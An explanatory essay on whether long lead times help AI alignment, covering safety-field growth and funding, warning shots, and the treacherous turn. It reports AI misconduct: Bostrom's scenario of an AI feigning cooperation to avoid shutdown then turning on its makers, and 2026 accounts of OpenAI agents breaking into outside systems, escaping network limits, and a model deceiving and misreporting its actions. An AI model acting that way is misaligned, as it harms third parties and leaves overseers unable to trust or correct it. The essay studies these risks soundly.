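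How developers divide the new labour between safety and capabilities also matters. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. According to CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next*, about 6% of the computing power that the company used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. The share was 12% for research that AI carried out. Anthropic considers both figures conservative because it counted work as capabilities research when it served both aims equally.

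## Whether mainstream AI research would take up safety

The early pessimists expected the people who built AI to leave alignment to somebody else, no matter how many decades they had. In a 2013 conversation with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of approaching some AGI project thirty years later and showing its staff a pile of results. If he was right, a long lead time would not by itself lead enough people to work on alignment.

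One reason for doubt was money. A 2015 open letter signed by many leading researchers, quoted in GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), described a cycle in which "even small improvements in performance are worth large sums of money" and so attract more investment. Alignment research offered no comparable return. The harm it was meant to prevent was decades away and would fall on everybody, so a company that paid for the research would bear the whole cost and get only a small part of the benefit.

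Yudkowsky had also tried to persuade would-be AGI builders one at a time, as he recalled in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008). He more or less convinced one who had thought it would be enough to find the right scoring rule for an evolutionary algorithm. He later met another, a creationist who had funding for his project. These people were on the fringe of the field, so his experience with them is weak evidence about how professors and large companies would respond.

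The main professional association for AI convened a panel in 2008 and 2009 that provides better evidence. Its members reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, but agreed that more research on understanding and checking the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Even so, GiveWell found that mainstream computer scientists paid the subject little attention until 2015.

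### Ng's comparison with Mars

In a February 2015 interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng said that in a few hundred years people might be dying of pollution on an overcrowded Mars, but that possibility did not make the problem productive to work on in 2015. He thought AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, and worried more about machines taking people's jobs.

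Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was far off. Translation programs had by then been trained on more paired English and Chinese text than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated much worse than people who had read a fraction as much. He concluded that human-level AI would need very different algorithms. His observation was correct, but it showed only that machines learned less efficiently than people. Developers later got good translations largely by training bigger networks on even more text.

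Ng also described the danger as software turning evil, and said that few people he talked to thought AI was on the way to consciousness. The pessimists worried about a system that competently pursues a badly specified goal, which requires neither malice nor consciousness. GiveWell looked for sophisticated arguments against preparing for the risk and mostly found objections that made the same mistake as Ng's.

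*Superintelligence 29* reports that Ng hoped criticism from Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and other thoughtful researchers would "finally lay that argument to rest". But both men signed the 2015 open letter, so researchers could be irritated by talk of killer robots and still want more safety research. Ng did not change his mind. He repeated the comparison with Mars at Stanford's business school in 2017, and SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) reports that he still considered the threat vastly exaggerated. By then Sam Altman, who had learned machine learning from Ng at Stanford and now ran OpenAI, held a very different view.

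### A very small field

MIRI's revenue in 2014 was $1.24 million, and the Future of Humanity Institute had an annual budget of about $1 million, which also covered work on other risks. The other three organisations on GiveWell's list were too new to have budget figures. Very few people working on the problem had much expertise in machine learning.

McAleese (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 50 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2015. A reader who was around at the time thought there were at most 30, and McAleese agreed that 50 was too high.

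### The small team

MIRI first responded to this neglect by setting out to build a Friendly AI itself. In a talk that went online in 2011, Yudkowsky said he was supposed to work out how to build a Friendly AI and then build one. He summed up the reasoning as "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." A participant quotes the talk in the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025).

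The commitment softened in 2013. Muehlhauser wrote that he and Yudkowsky had compromised on a mission statement under which MIRI would do research, raise awareness and give advice, and would build such an AI only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped that building one would not be necessary.

In the exchange about economic growth, Yudkowsky said he might trust a government to run a Manhattan Project with thousands of researchers, provided it had a record of good sense and its officials understood the danger. Strict secrecy would let more people share the work without leaking ideas that would help others build unfriendly AI. The project would have ended the neglect of safety research, but he wrote that it "might not cure required serial depth", meaning that some of the work might still have to be done in sequence. He also usually regarded such a project as politically impossible.

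Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote the 2025 essay and had argued against MIRI's plan since 2004, thinks people could have seen that the plan was bad even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy. The team would have had to rely on its own novel moral philosophy, and it would have acquired enormous power that most people, had they known, would not have trusted it with. A small team could also easily miss a hidden safety problem, so it could never be confident enough to switch the system on. Launching anyway would be reckless, and the project would be pointless if the team never launched.

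Dai's remaining objection is that MIRI's plan predictably inspired competitors. Shane Legg first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000. In 2010 he co-founded DeepMind, after Yudkowsky had introduced its founders to the investor Peter Thiel.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that Dai was confusing building a Friendly AI with talking about AI risk. He doubted that DeepMind's founders ever saw MIRI as a rival to beat. He thought that talking about AI risk probably brought advanced AI closer, but that it also built the field of alignment. Byrnes accepted that Dai's other objections describe real dangers, but thought that any group that built superintelligence would face them, including a large international laboratory. He understood MIRI's case to be that its plan was very bad and every alternative was worse. He warned that about a quarter of his reply was devil's advocacy.

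Dai instead proposed producing more geniuses, by methods such as embryo selection, and delaying AI until they were old enough to work on the problem. Byrnes thought more geniuses would bring both alignment and dangerous AI sooner, since most existing geniuses do not work on alignment. Yudkowsky had been less sure than either of them, and had once written that he "may switch jobs" if enhancing human intelligence proved easier and safer than Friendly AI.

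Carl Shulman defended a small team by arguing that it could be organised to abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the debate took place, thinks MIRI later did this. It pursued confidential research for several years, saw that it was not working and stopped. He also doubts that MIRI's main plan, in the decade he has known its researchers, was to build an AI itself. Shulman's argument is a good answer to the charge of recklessness, but when the only team at work stops, those years are lost and nobody else is ready to take over.

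The later pessimists have given up on the idea of a trustworthy group building superintelligence first. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, argues that it does not matter whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build it, because neither would know how to control it. Others still pursue the idea, with far more money. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, reports that Safe Superintelligence, a company with "one goal and one product", has raised $8 billion.

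### How the field grew

Instead of MIRI's plan, Bostrom had recommended assembling a capable group of supporters, including well-informed donors, and shaping the culture of the field as it grew. The obvious objection to the prediction of neglect is that the field could grow, as Bostrom's plan assumed. A field with thirty researchers could have many more thirty years later. GiveWell even worried that so many people would join once the danger became clear that early work would prove redundant, though it thought a mature field might take years to build.

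The change had begun shortly before Ng's interview. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit in Boston, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico and published the open letter, which called for more research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell, the founders of DeepMind and the president of the professional association that had convened the sceptical panel.

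It was unclear how many of the signatories were worried about losing control of AI, which was only one topic in a long accompanying document. GiveWell saw cause for concern in both cases. Either the experts took the risk seriously, or they had signed without thinking much about it, which meant that the people best placed to examine the risk were not doing so.

Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, and it received more than 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million. Many applicants may have already wanted to do this work and lacked only the money, or they may have rewritten existing proposals to sound relevant, as Yudkowsky had warned in 2008.

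In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues, most of them at Google or OpenAI, published "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". They explained their five problems using a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase to finish faster, or cover its own camera so that it sees no mess. Its owner can check its work only occasionally. It must not experiment by putting a wet mop into an electrical socket, and it must notice when a factory floor differs from the offices where it learned to clean. Machine-learning researchers could start work on any of these problems immediately, unlike the diamond problem.

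Funders then took up the subject too. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* records that Open Philanthropy, which had grown out of GiveWell, made it a focus in 2016. The next year it granted $3.75 million to MIRI and $30 million to OpenAI, which was also trying to build AGI. Amodei, who had advised GiveWell on its 2015 review, left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021. The British and American governments set up safety institutes in 2023.

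McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025, of whom 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. The career advisers 80,000 Hours also estimated about 400, with a range of 200 to 1,000, in *How many people are working directly on reducing existential risk from AI?* (2023). McAleese estimated each organisation's staff from its website, LinkedIn and publications. One reader noticed that McAleese had revised his figures for past years upwards, and suggested that he might still be missing a third to a half of the field.

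His figures imply that technical staff grew by 21% a year. This is probably too low, because he assumed that each organisation had always been as large as it was in 2025, which inflates the early headcounts. Growth from at most 30 people in 2015 to 600 in 2025 would be at least 35% a year, though the definition of safety work may have loosened over the decade.

If the field never had more than 30 people before 2015, it did at most 450 researcher-years of work between 2000 and 2015, and technical researchers did more than that in 2025 alone. This strongly supports the view that more time brings more researchers. But it also means that almost nobody worked on the problem for the first fifteen years, and if Yudkowsky was right about sequential work, the researchers who arrived later cannot make up for that lost time.

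Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to technical safety, security and field-building in 2024, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. That is about 75 times the combined yearly income of MIRI and Bostrom's institute a decade earlier. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports that this one non-profit obtained those commitments in 2025. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the adviser Longview directed over $60 million that year, more than twice its 2024 figure, and another funder, Macroscopic Ventures, planned to give $100 million in 2026. Leicht, in *The Flood* (2026), expects much more from employees of AI companies who become rich when their employers go public.

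People disagree about whether 1,100 people is a lot. One of McAleese's readers pointed out that Britain alone had about 690,900 full-time jobs in green industries in 2023. McAleese replied that the Apollo programme took about 400,000 people, but one person discovered the law of gravitation, and a few thousand focused people had been enough for some major technical projects. If Soares is right that alignment researchers' efforts don't add together, both comparisons are too hopeful.

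### Safety staff inside the companies

The leading AI companies do not publish how many people they employ to work on safety. For Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (2026), the columnist Parmy Olson asked the research firm Glass.ai to count them from LinkedIn profiles, company websites and other public sources. Glass.ai found 373 people working on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic employed 119 of the 373.

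The first three companies said the estimates were too low but would not provide better ones, and xAI did not reply. Anthropic added that safety work runs through all its main teams, so counting job titles misses much of it. But Glass.ai had counted generously, including temporary fellows and people who look for security bugs. The share of research staff who work on safety is probably higher than 3.4%, since many of the 11,000 must work in sales, law and administration.

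Headcount is also a poor guide to results. About a dozen of DeepMind's roughly 4,000 people did the core work on protein folding that won its chief executive a Nobel Prize. Anthropic's figure of 6% for safety's share of the computing power used in its AI research understates the safety work, because some of that work depends more on human expertise than on computing, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

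Companies can also withdraw support quickly. In 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left.

### What counts as alignment work

Pessimists reply that most of this growth has missed the central problem. Soares argued in 2022 that a system's abilities may suddenly carry over to many new kinds of task while its good behaviour does not, and that hardly anyone was working on this. Yudkowsky wrote that year that nearly everyone in the field had chosen problems where they could appear to succeed and publish a paper.

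The counts cover very different activities, and someone can work seriously on safety for years without working on the problem Yudkowsky had in mind. Glass.ai included people who stop chatbots from driving users into psychosis. McAleese's largest category combines research on supervising systems that are hard to check and research on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting forbidden answers from a chatbot. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* (2026), complains that even at Anthropic, whose safety culture he thinks is the best, many people believe that "all the problems are prosaic", meaning that ordinary engineering will solve them. He also reports that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned because he thought the company was careless, though Robinson is not especially worried about human extinction.

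But the pessimists may have defined the central problem too narrowly. In 2015 Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt gave GiveWell a list of useful research that contained almost none of MIRI's mathematics. They wanted systems that learn what people value, know when they are likely to be wrong, behave well in unfamiliar conditions and make decisions that people can understand. GiveWell thought progress toward such systems could reduce both the risk of losing control of AI and the risk of more ordinary accidents.

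Some of the later work supports them. For example, the reward-seeking experiment by Apollo Research and OpenAI used ordinary machine-learning methods to study a problem that MIRI had raised. Very little work has ever met Yudkowsky's standard, and MIRI's leaders came to think that their own research had failed too. The problem may be that hard, but a standard that nearly all work fails does little to help a funder tell useful projects from useless ones.

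The two sides disagree about whether methods that work on present systems will keep working on much more capable ones. At least one large funder, the UK AI Security Institute, accepts that they may not. It gives this as a reason for its Alignment Project, which has made 60 grants and raised £27 million from governments, companies and charities. Even if only one in ten of McAleese's technical researchers works on something Yudkowsky would count, that would be 60 people, twice the highest number that his reader would accept for the whole field in 2015.

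### Safety compared with capabilities

A larger safety field does not help much if the rest of AI research grows just as fast. Suppose dangerous AI arrives once people have done *K* researcher-years of capabilities work, and there are always *r* safety researchers for each capabilities researcher. Then

safety work done by that time = *r* × *K*.

If *K* is 100,000 and *r* is 3%, the total is 3,000 researcher-years however fast the two fields grow together, and only a higher ratio would raise it. Doubling both workforces produces the same total in half the time, which leaves fewer calendar years for work that must happen in sequence.

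| What grew | Period | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Technical safety researchers | 2022 to 2025 | from about 300 to 600, or 26% a year |
| OpenAI's staff | 2021 to about 2025 | from about 300 to 3,000 |
| OpenAI's computing power | 2023 to 2025 | about 17-fold |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold a year |

The staff figures for OpenAI come from a reader of McAleese's post, who guessed that capabilities staff across the industry were growing by 30 to 40% a year. Safety staff may have grown about as fast over the whole decade, but probably not since 2022. Tetley (2026), in *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*, reports that OpenAI intended to nearly double its staff in 2026.

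Computing power has grown by much more. OpenAI's 17-fold increase comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, and the worldwide figure from its *Data Insights* (2026). About half of OpenAI's increase served customers rather than research in 2025. Investors put $23 billion into 29 new AI laboratories over two years, according to Singh. The annual average is nearly 70 times what Coefficient Giving committed in 2024, though some of those laboratories also work on safety.

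Published research shows a similar pattern. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) describes a Georgetown University study that found safety made up about 2% of AI research, even under a definition broad enough to include bias. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022. But if the number of machine-learning papers doubled every two years, as McAleese's reader believed, it grew nearly sixfold over the same period, and safety's share may not have risen.

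The early pessimists were wrong to expect that hardly anyone else would work on AI safety. Within about ten years of Ng's remark, the field had government grants, professional careers and teams at the leading companies, and some of those companies' executives advocated for it. The pessimists were right that capabilities would get most of the money and people, and the gap in computing power has probably widened. Success in drawing attention to AI may have contributed to this, if Dai is right about DeepMind.

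The pessimists' original prediction still fits China fairly well, though for a different reason. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* (2026) reports that technical safety research there is growing, but independent safety work has "basically no money", largely because the law makes it hard for rich donors to fund independent organisations. Talented graduates in Beijing would like to do the work full-time, but people around them expect them to get a "real" job eventually.

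## Whether warning signs would arrive and be acted on

Even if safety research is a small part of a growing industry, AI systems might fail badly enough to change that. Air travel became safe largely because investigators worked out why aircraft crashed, manufacturers changed their designs, and regulators made the changes compulsory. An optimist can expect the same from decades of AI development, with weak systems failing in public long before any system could end civilisation. On this view, researchers will learn from each failure, companies will lose money and governments will be alarmed, so safety efforts will grow with the danger and peak before a failure could be irreversible.

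People in the field call an AI failure that alerts people to the danger a warning shot. Warning shots would make alignment tractable only if they came early enough, people acted on them, and the lessons applied to the first system that could cause an irreversible catastrophe. The pessimists doubted all three conditions, but their arguments about the lessons are much stronger than their arguments about the signs.

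### Why Yudkowsky expected no alarm

Yudkowsky's 2017 essay on fire alarms was a reply to people who thought it was too early to work on alignment. He thought they were waiting for an event that would make it clear to everybody that AGI was near, and he argued that no such event would come. He borrowed a comparison from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that if we knew aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. He added that anyone who preferred to wait should at least have a schedule of what to start and when, and that nobody had produced one.

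Yudkowsky gave examples of experts who failed to foresee their own breakthroughs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky argued that everyone else would be even more surprised, because the date of a breakthrough depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts know less.

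He meant that a researcher who cannot see how to do something feels much the same whether success is two years away or fifty, not that "fifty years" always turns out to be two. One reader compared this to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, including the last, you should expect to need twenty more. Likewise, if the final insight needed for AGI had a 5% chance of arriving each year, an honest forecaster would say "about twenty years" every year until it came.

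Yudkowsky chose these examples, and the history of nuclear physics also includes a counterexample, in which a few people acted while the evidence was still arguable. Leo Szilard patented the idea of a chain reaction in 1934. In August 1939, more than three years before Fermi's reactor ran, he got Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs.

Yudkowsky had better evidence about AI forecasters. At a conference, he heard a panel of famous researchers agree that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do in the next two years. After a silence, one suggested a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any. Another suggested a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can use common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. The best programs then scored 50 to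 60%, and one soon reached about 70%. He concluded that the panel's confidence about AGI had not come from any model of future progress.

He also cited a survey of 352 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Some respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 44 years, while others, asked about every occupation instead, gave 121 years. Readers of the essay pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular occupations, and may have pushed the final date back to stay consistent. Even so, people can't use a forecast that nearly triples with the wording to decide when to start work.

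Yudkowsky expected every warning sign to be open to dispute. When a program does something impressive, we learn partly that AI has advanced and partly that the task was easier than it looked. He thought Deep Blue's victory at chess in 1997 had mostly taught people about chess, not AI. AlphaGo, which beat leading Go players in 2016 and 2017, looked to him more like a real advance because its methods were fairly general. But he could not say whether it meant that AGI was ten years away, and a sceptic could call Go another easy case. He therefore expected people to stay about equally uncertain until very shortly before AGI arrived, while heads of major research groups kept publishing articles arguing against the worry.

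That last prediction has mostly failed. Yudkowsky imagined sceptics near the end objecting that no AI was writing computer science papers or holding a truly sensible conversation. AI now does both, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly called for slower development. He could reply that we are now very near the end.

### The smoke-filled room

The idea of a fire alarm comes from an experiment that psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They let smoke into a room through a vent while students filled out a questionnaire. According to a textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75% of students who were alone reported the smoke within four minutes. Only 12% of the three-person groups had done so by then, and in five of the eight groups nobody ever did. Yudkowsky gave the same figures, and added that a student sitting with two actors who pretended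 not to care reported the smoke only 10% of the time.

If three students had each independently been 75% likely to report the smoke, at least one would have done so 98% of the time (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38%. Eight groups are too few to measure the effect precisely, but it was clearly large.

Yudkowsky thought people stay in a smoke-filled room because nobody wants to look frightened. Each person tries to appear calm while glancing at the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but everyone knows that the others hear it too, so people can leave without embarrassment. He thought AI researchers already had warning signs, but would never get the equivalent of an alarm that let them act on those signs without embarrassment.

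The students who stayed gave a different explanation. Grace (2021), in her reply *Beyond Fire Alarms*, quotes the psychologists' finding that these students said they had decided there was no fire. Many thought the smoke was steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two suspected a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Almost all denied that the other people in the room had influenced them. Grace doesn't count this strongly against Yudkowsky, because people who don't want to look scared may sincerely convince themselves that there is no danger.

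Evidence from real emergencies is more encouraging. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time. This was more likely when more people were around. Each individual could still be reluctant, since if ten bystanders each have a 20% chance of stepping in, someone will do so 89% of the time. But while one person is enough to report smoke or break up a fight, one worried AI researcher can't make several competing companies slow down, so everyone else's reluctance matters much more.

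### Grace's reply

Grace agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay. She disputed his account of how people escape from danger, and doubted that even fire alarms work the way he described. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant sitting with actors stayed put despite both the smoke and a ringing alarm. A 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester killed ten people, all of them in its restaurant, where some diners had heard the alarms but wanted to finish their meals. When alarms do empty a building, she thought, it is often because a school or landlord has ordered people to leave, because the noise is unbearable, or because people were asleep and did not know about the fire.

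She thought people usually become concerned gradually. Somebody asks whether the others can smell something, somebody else goes to look, and the group grows more or less worried as people compare impressions. She thought societies do much the same. No single event made concern about recombinant DNA or the ozone layer respectable to everyone at once. A few scientists worried about experiments with recombinant DNA, and their concern spread until it led to the Asilomar conference, though some of their colleagues objected throughout. Small groups were investigating damage to the ozone layer before a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, after which several countries banned CFCs.

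Grace also pointed out that people build fire alarms. Somebody decides in advance how much smoke should set one off and who must then leave, before caution can make anyone look frightened. She suggested doing the same for AI by choosing measurable thresholds early, getting powerful institutions to agree on what should happen if a threshold is crossed, and giving someone inside each company the authority to stop a project.

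In a footnote, she wrote that she was more worried about AI than average and suspected that coordinated action would come too late. Her disagreement with Yudkowsky is therefore mostly about what to do in the meantime. If concern spreads gradually, surveys, public statements and small discussions can speed it up, and people can keep adjusting to new evidence instead of choosing between panic and waiting. Yudkowsky's claim that people would stay equally uncertain until the end looks wrong, but his advice not to wait for an unspecified sign is still sound because it does not depend on how fire alarms work.

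### Whether warning shots change policy

Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, used the COVID-19 pandemic as a test. In early 2021 he had urged people worried about AI to do everything they could to make governments sensible about biological risk, as a practice run. He had in mind a ban on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous or more transmissible in order to study them. This should have been an easy case, because a pandemic had just killed millions of people, governments fund many of the laboratories, and few people profit from the work. By late 2022 he thought campaigners had achieved "approximately nothing". AI has far more money behind it, and the argument for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

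Yudkowsky had proposed a general version of this in 2017, which he called the law of continued failure. He argued that an institution that fails badly and obviously will probably respond badly to the next shock too, because one that could respond well would have avoided the first failure. This is too strong to be a law. One person who replied to Soares gave as counterexamples the work on the Y2K computer bug, the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the tracking of asteroids, and the Nunn–Lugar programme, in which the United States helped to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. Another said that campaigners normally allow six to ten years to get a major law passed, so a year or two was too short a test. A third, in Britain, had found pandemic policy easy to influence.

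One of Soares's defenders answered that AGI is a much harder problem than any of these, so a government would have to perform better than any government ever has. He quoted Yudkowsky's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, which the great powers could control partly because uranium is scarce and centrifuges are hard to build. In his comparison, AI is more like a bomb that makes its owners richer as it gets more powerful, until at some unknown point it ignites the atmosphere. This is a good reason to doubt that a warning shot would work for AI as it has for other dangers. An AI that breaks into a well-defended computer system has also shown that it can do valuable work, so the news may attract investors as well as regulators.

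Preparation affects the response too. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes one person who reacted to ChatGPT by immediately expecting AI to exceed human ability within their lifetime, because they had spent years working out what such a system would imply. The essay argues that several earlier warning shots failed because even the experts could not agree on what was happening. If that is right, decades of lead time are useful even without early technical progress, because people can prepare to recognise a warning and have a plan ready when it comes.

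### The treacherous turn

In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book, Bostrom imagines how people could respond sensibly to every failure for decades and still be misled. A driverless truck crashes and a military drone kills civilians. Investigators find that the AI systems made errors of judgement, so engineers build smarter ones, and accidents become rarer. People conclude from the data that smarter AI is safer. A project then tests an early AGI in isolation and finds that it behaves better as its intelligence rises. By this point, anyone still predicting disaster has been wrong for decades. The researchers release the AGI because it seems safe, and it turns on them.

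Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI with the wrong goals cooperates while it is weak and pursues those goals openly once nobody can stop it. It would usually cooperate to keep its makers from shutting it down or changing it. But it might accept being shut down if it expected them to give its successor a similar goal. It could then malfunction in a way that led them to trust the next system more.

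An AI doesn't need to plan any of this from the beginning. In another of Bostrom's examples, the makers give an AI the goal of making the project's sponsor happy. At first it pursues this goal by being helpful and earning money, because it has no other way. Later it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the same goal better. Testing the weaker version for hidden hostility would not have given any warning, because it had none.

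Good behaviour is evidence of alignment only if a misaligned system would be less likely to behave well. Suppose developers think a system is equally likely to be aligned or deceptive, that an aligned system always passes their tests, and that a deceptive one has a 2% chance of failing each one. If the system passes 100 independent tests, the probability that it is deceptive falls from 50% to about 12%. If a deceptive system never fails, the probability stays at 50% however many tests it passes.

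In an online discussion of the passage, one critic objected that large language models are already general AIs, and that their good behavior is clearly not part of a plan to strike later. The critic argued that they do what people want, which is quite different from Bostrom's story. The objection has some force, because current models misbehave often and clumsily, and sometimes write out their reasons, so developers have had warnings at a stage where Bostrom imagined only reassurance. But this is mostly evidence about systems that are bad at hiding things, and the AI in the electrode example had nothing to hide until it thought of the electrodes.

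### The first critical try

In 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons for expecting AGI to kill everyone. He thought practically all of the danger came from having to align AGI on the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system able to cause an irreversible catastrophe. Developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems beforehand, but if the first system this dangerous is misaligned, nobody will be left to correct the mistake.

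Yudkowsky thought alignment was possible in principle. He expected that if we could go back four years and try again every time an AGI destroyed the world, we would find out within a hundred years which ideas worked. He also thought that if we had a textbook from a century in the future containing all the simple methods that work reliably, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

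Yudkowsky took an example from neural networks. For decades, most researchers used a fairly complicated curve, the sigmoid, to determine how strongly each artificial neuron responds to its input *x*. Sigmoids make networks with many layers hard to train. A much simpler rule, max(*x*, 0), works far better, but researchers took decades to discover it, test it and make it popular. This delay was not dangerous, because a network that trains badly does not kill anybody. He expected the first attempt at an aligned superintelligence to rely on methods as poor as sigmoids.

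In Yudkowsky's thought experiment, researchers have a hundred years and can retry after failing, but lead time alone does not allow retries. Suppose that any one approach to alignment has a 10% chance of working. If failures are survivable, twenty independent attempts give an 88% chance that at least one succeeds, even if nobody learns anything from the failures. With a single attempt, the chance is 10%. A century of preparation adds no attempts, so it can only raise that 10%, through theory and experiments on weaker systems.

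People sometimes get things right on the first critical try. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt in July 1969, two months after Apollo 10 had rehearsed the mission by taking a lander to within about 16 kilometres of the surface. The rehearsal was useful because the spacecraft and the Moon's gravity were nearly the same for both missions. Yudkowsky gave reasons to expect rehearsals with AI to be less reliable. A more intelligent system has options that a weaker one lacks. Some problems may appear only at dangerous levels of ability, or may return in a stronger system after developers have fixed them in a weaker one.

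One such problem is an AI that changes its behaviour to look more aligned than it is. For lack of better information, he guessed that this problem is about average in how early it appears. If so, around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after it, when systems may be able to hide them. He granted that researchers could deliberately produce some of the later problems in weaker systems and study them there, as Apollo Research and OpenAI have since tried to do with reward-seeking. But this would be enough only if researchers foresaw all the really dangerous problems and their solutions kept working in far more capable systems.

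### What gradual progress changes

How well the rehearsals work depends partly on how fast AI improves. If developers train a new generation of models every six months, they will see twenty generations during a ten-year rise from AGI to superintelligence, but perhaps none during a three-month rise. In a slow rise, each lesson has to hold only for a slightly more capable system. A model that fails halfway may do serious harm without wiping out humanity, and people could use other systems of similar ability to detect and resist it. Ten years is also long enough to pass a law, even by the campaigners' estimate.

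A slow rise still includes a first critical try, because one of the twenty generations will be the first that could take control, and developers may not know which one. Small risks of an unnoticed misalignment also compound from one generation to the next, as they do when an AI keeps rewriting itself. Most such failures would be survivable, which is the main benefit of going slowly, but an unnoticed one could carry over into the next generation, especially if developers use each model to help build its successor.

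Yudkowsky also expected that two years after the leading developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Making the first system safe would then not be enough, because each of the others would face its own critical try, perhaps with less care. During a slow rise in capabilities, all of these developers would have to heed the warnings.

### What companies and governments did in 2026

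Recent events are the best test so far of whether people respond to warning signs. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The Australian government and the United Nations later discovered that OpenAI's agents had used similar methods to get into their websites. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that one model reached Australia's health system database.

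In September another agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the company stopped that training run and paused all work in which its most capable models used tools. It also introduced a system to catch misbehaving agents faster.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the model showed more deception than its predecessor in alignment tests and did not always accurately disclose what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. But it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, told the Wall Street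 Journal that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its instructions and stopping it from being lazy.

OpenAI gave up a product launch a day before its annual developer conference because the model did not meet its safety standards. This decision counts against the view that companies will ignore every warning sign. The episode is close to the kind of alarm Grace recommended. It differs from Bostrom's story because the more capable model did worse on the tests, so nobody could take the results as proof that smarter AI is safer.

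But cancelling a release mainly protects the public from a product. Mint reports that many of the known incidents involved internal models that OpenAI never intended to release. A system capable of the catastrophe the pessimists feared might cause it during training or internal use, before anyone decided whether to launch it. OpenAI also kept refining the underlying model and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The reward-seeking experiment suggests that a model can do better on alignment tests without having better aims.

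In July 2026, over 1,100 people who work at AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. A commenter on Soares's 2022 essay had mentioned a prediction market that gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The letter suggests that many have since done so, though perhaps more because AI was automating research so quickly than because of any one event. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could keep pace. According to Reuters, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the idea.

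In a November essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", Amodei calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

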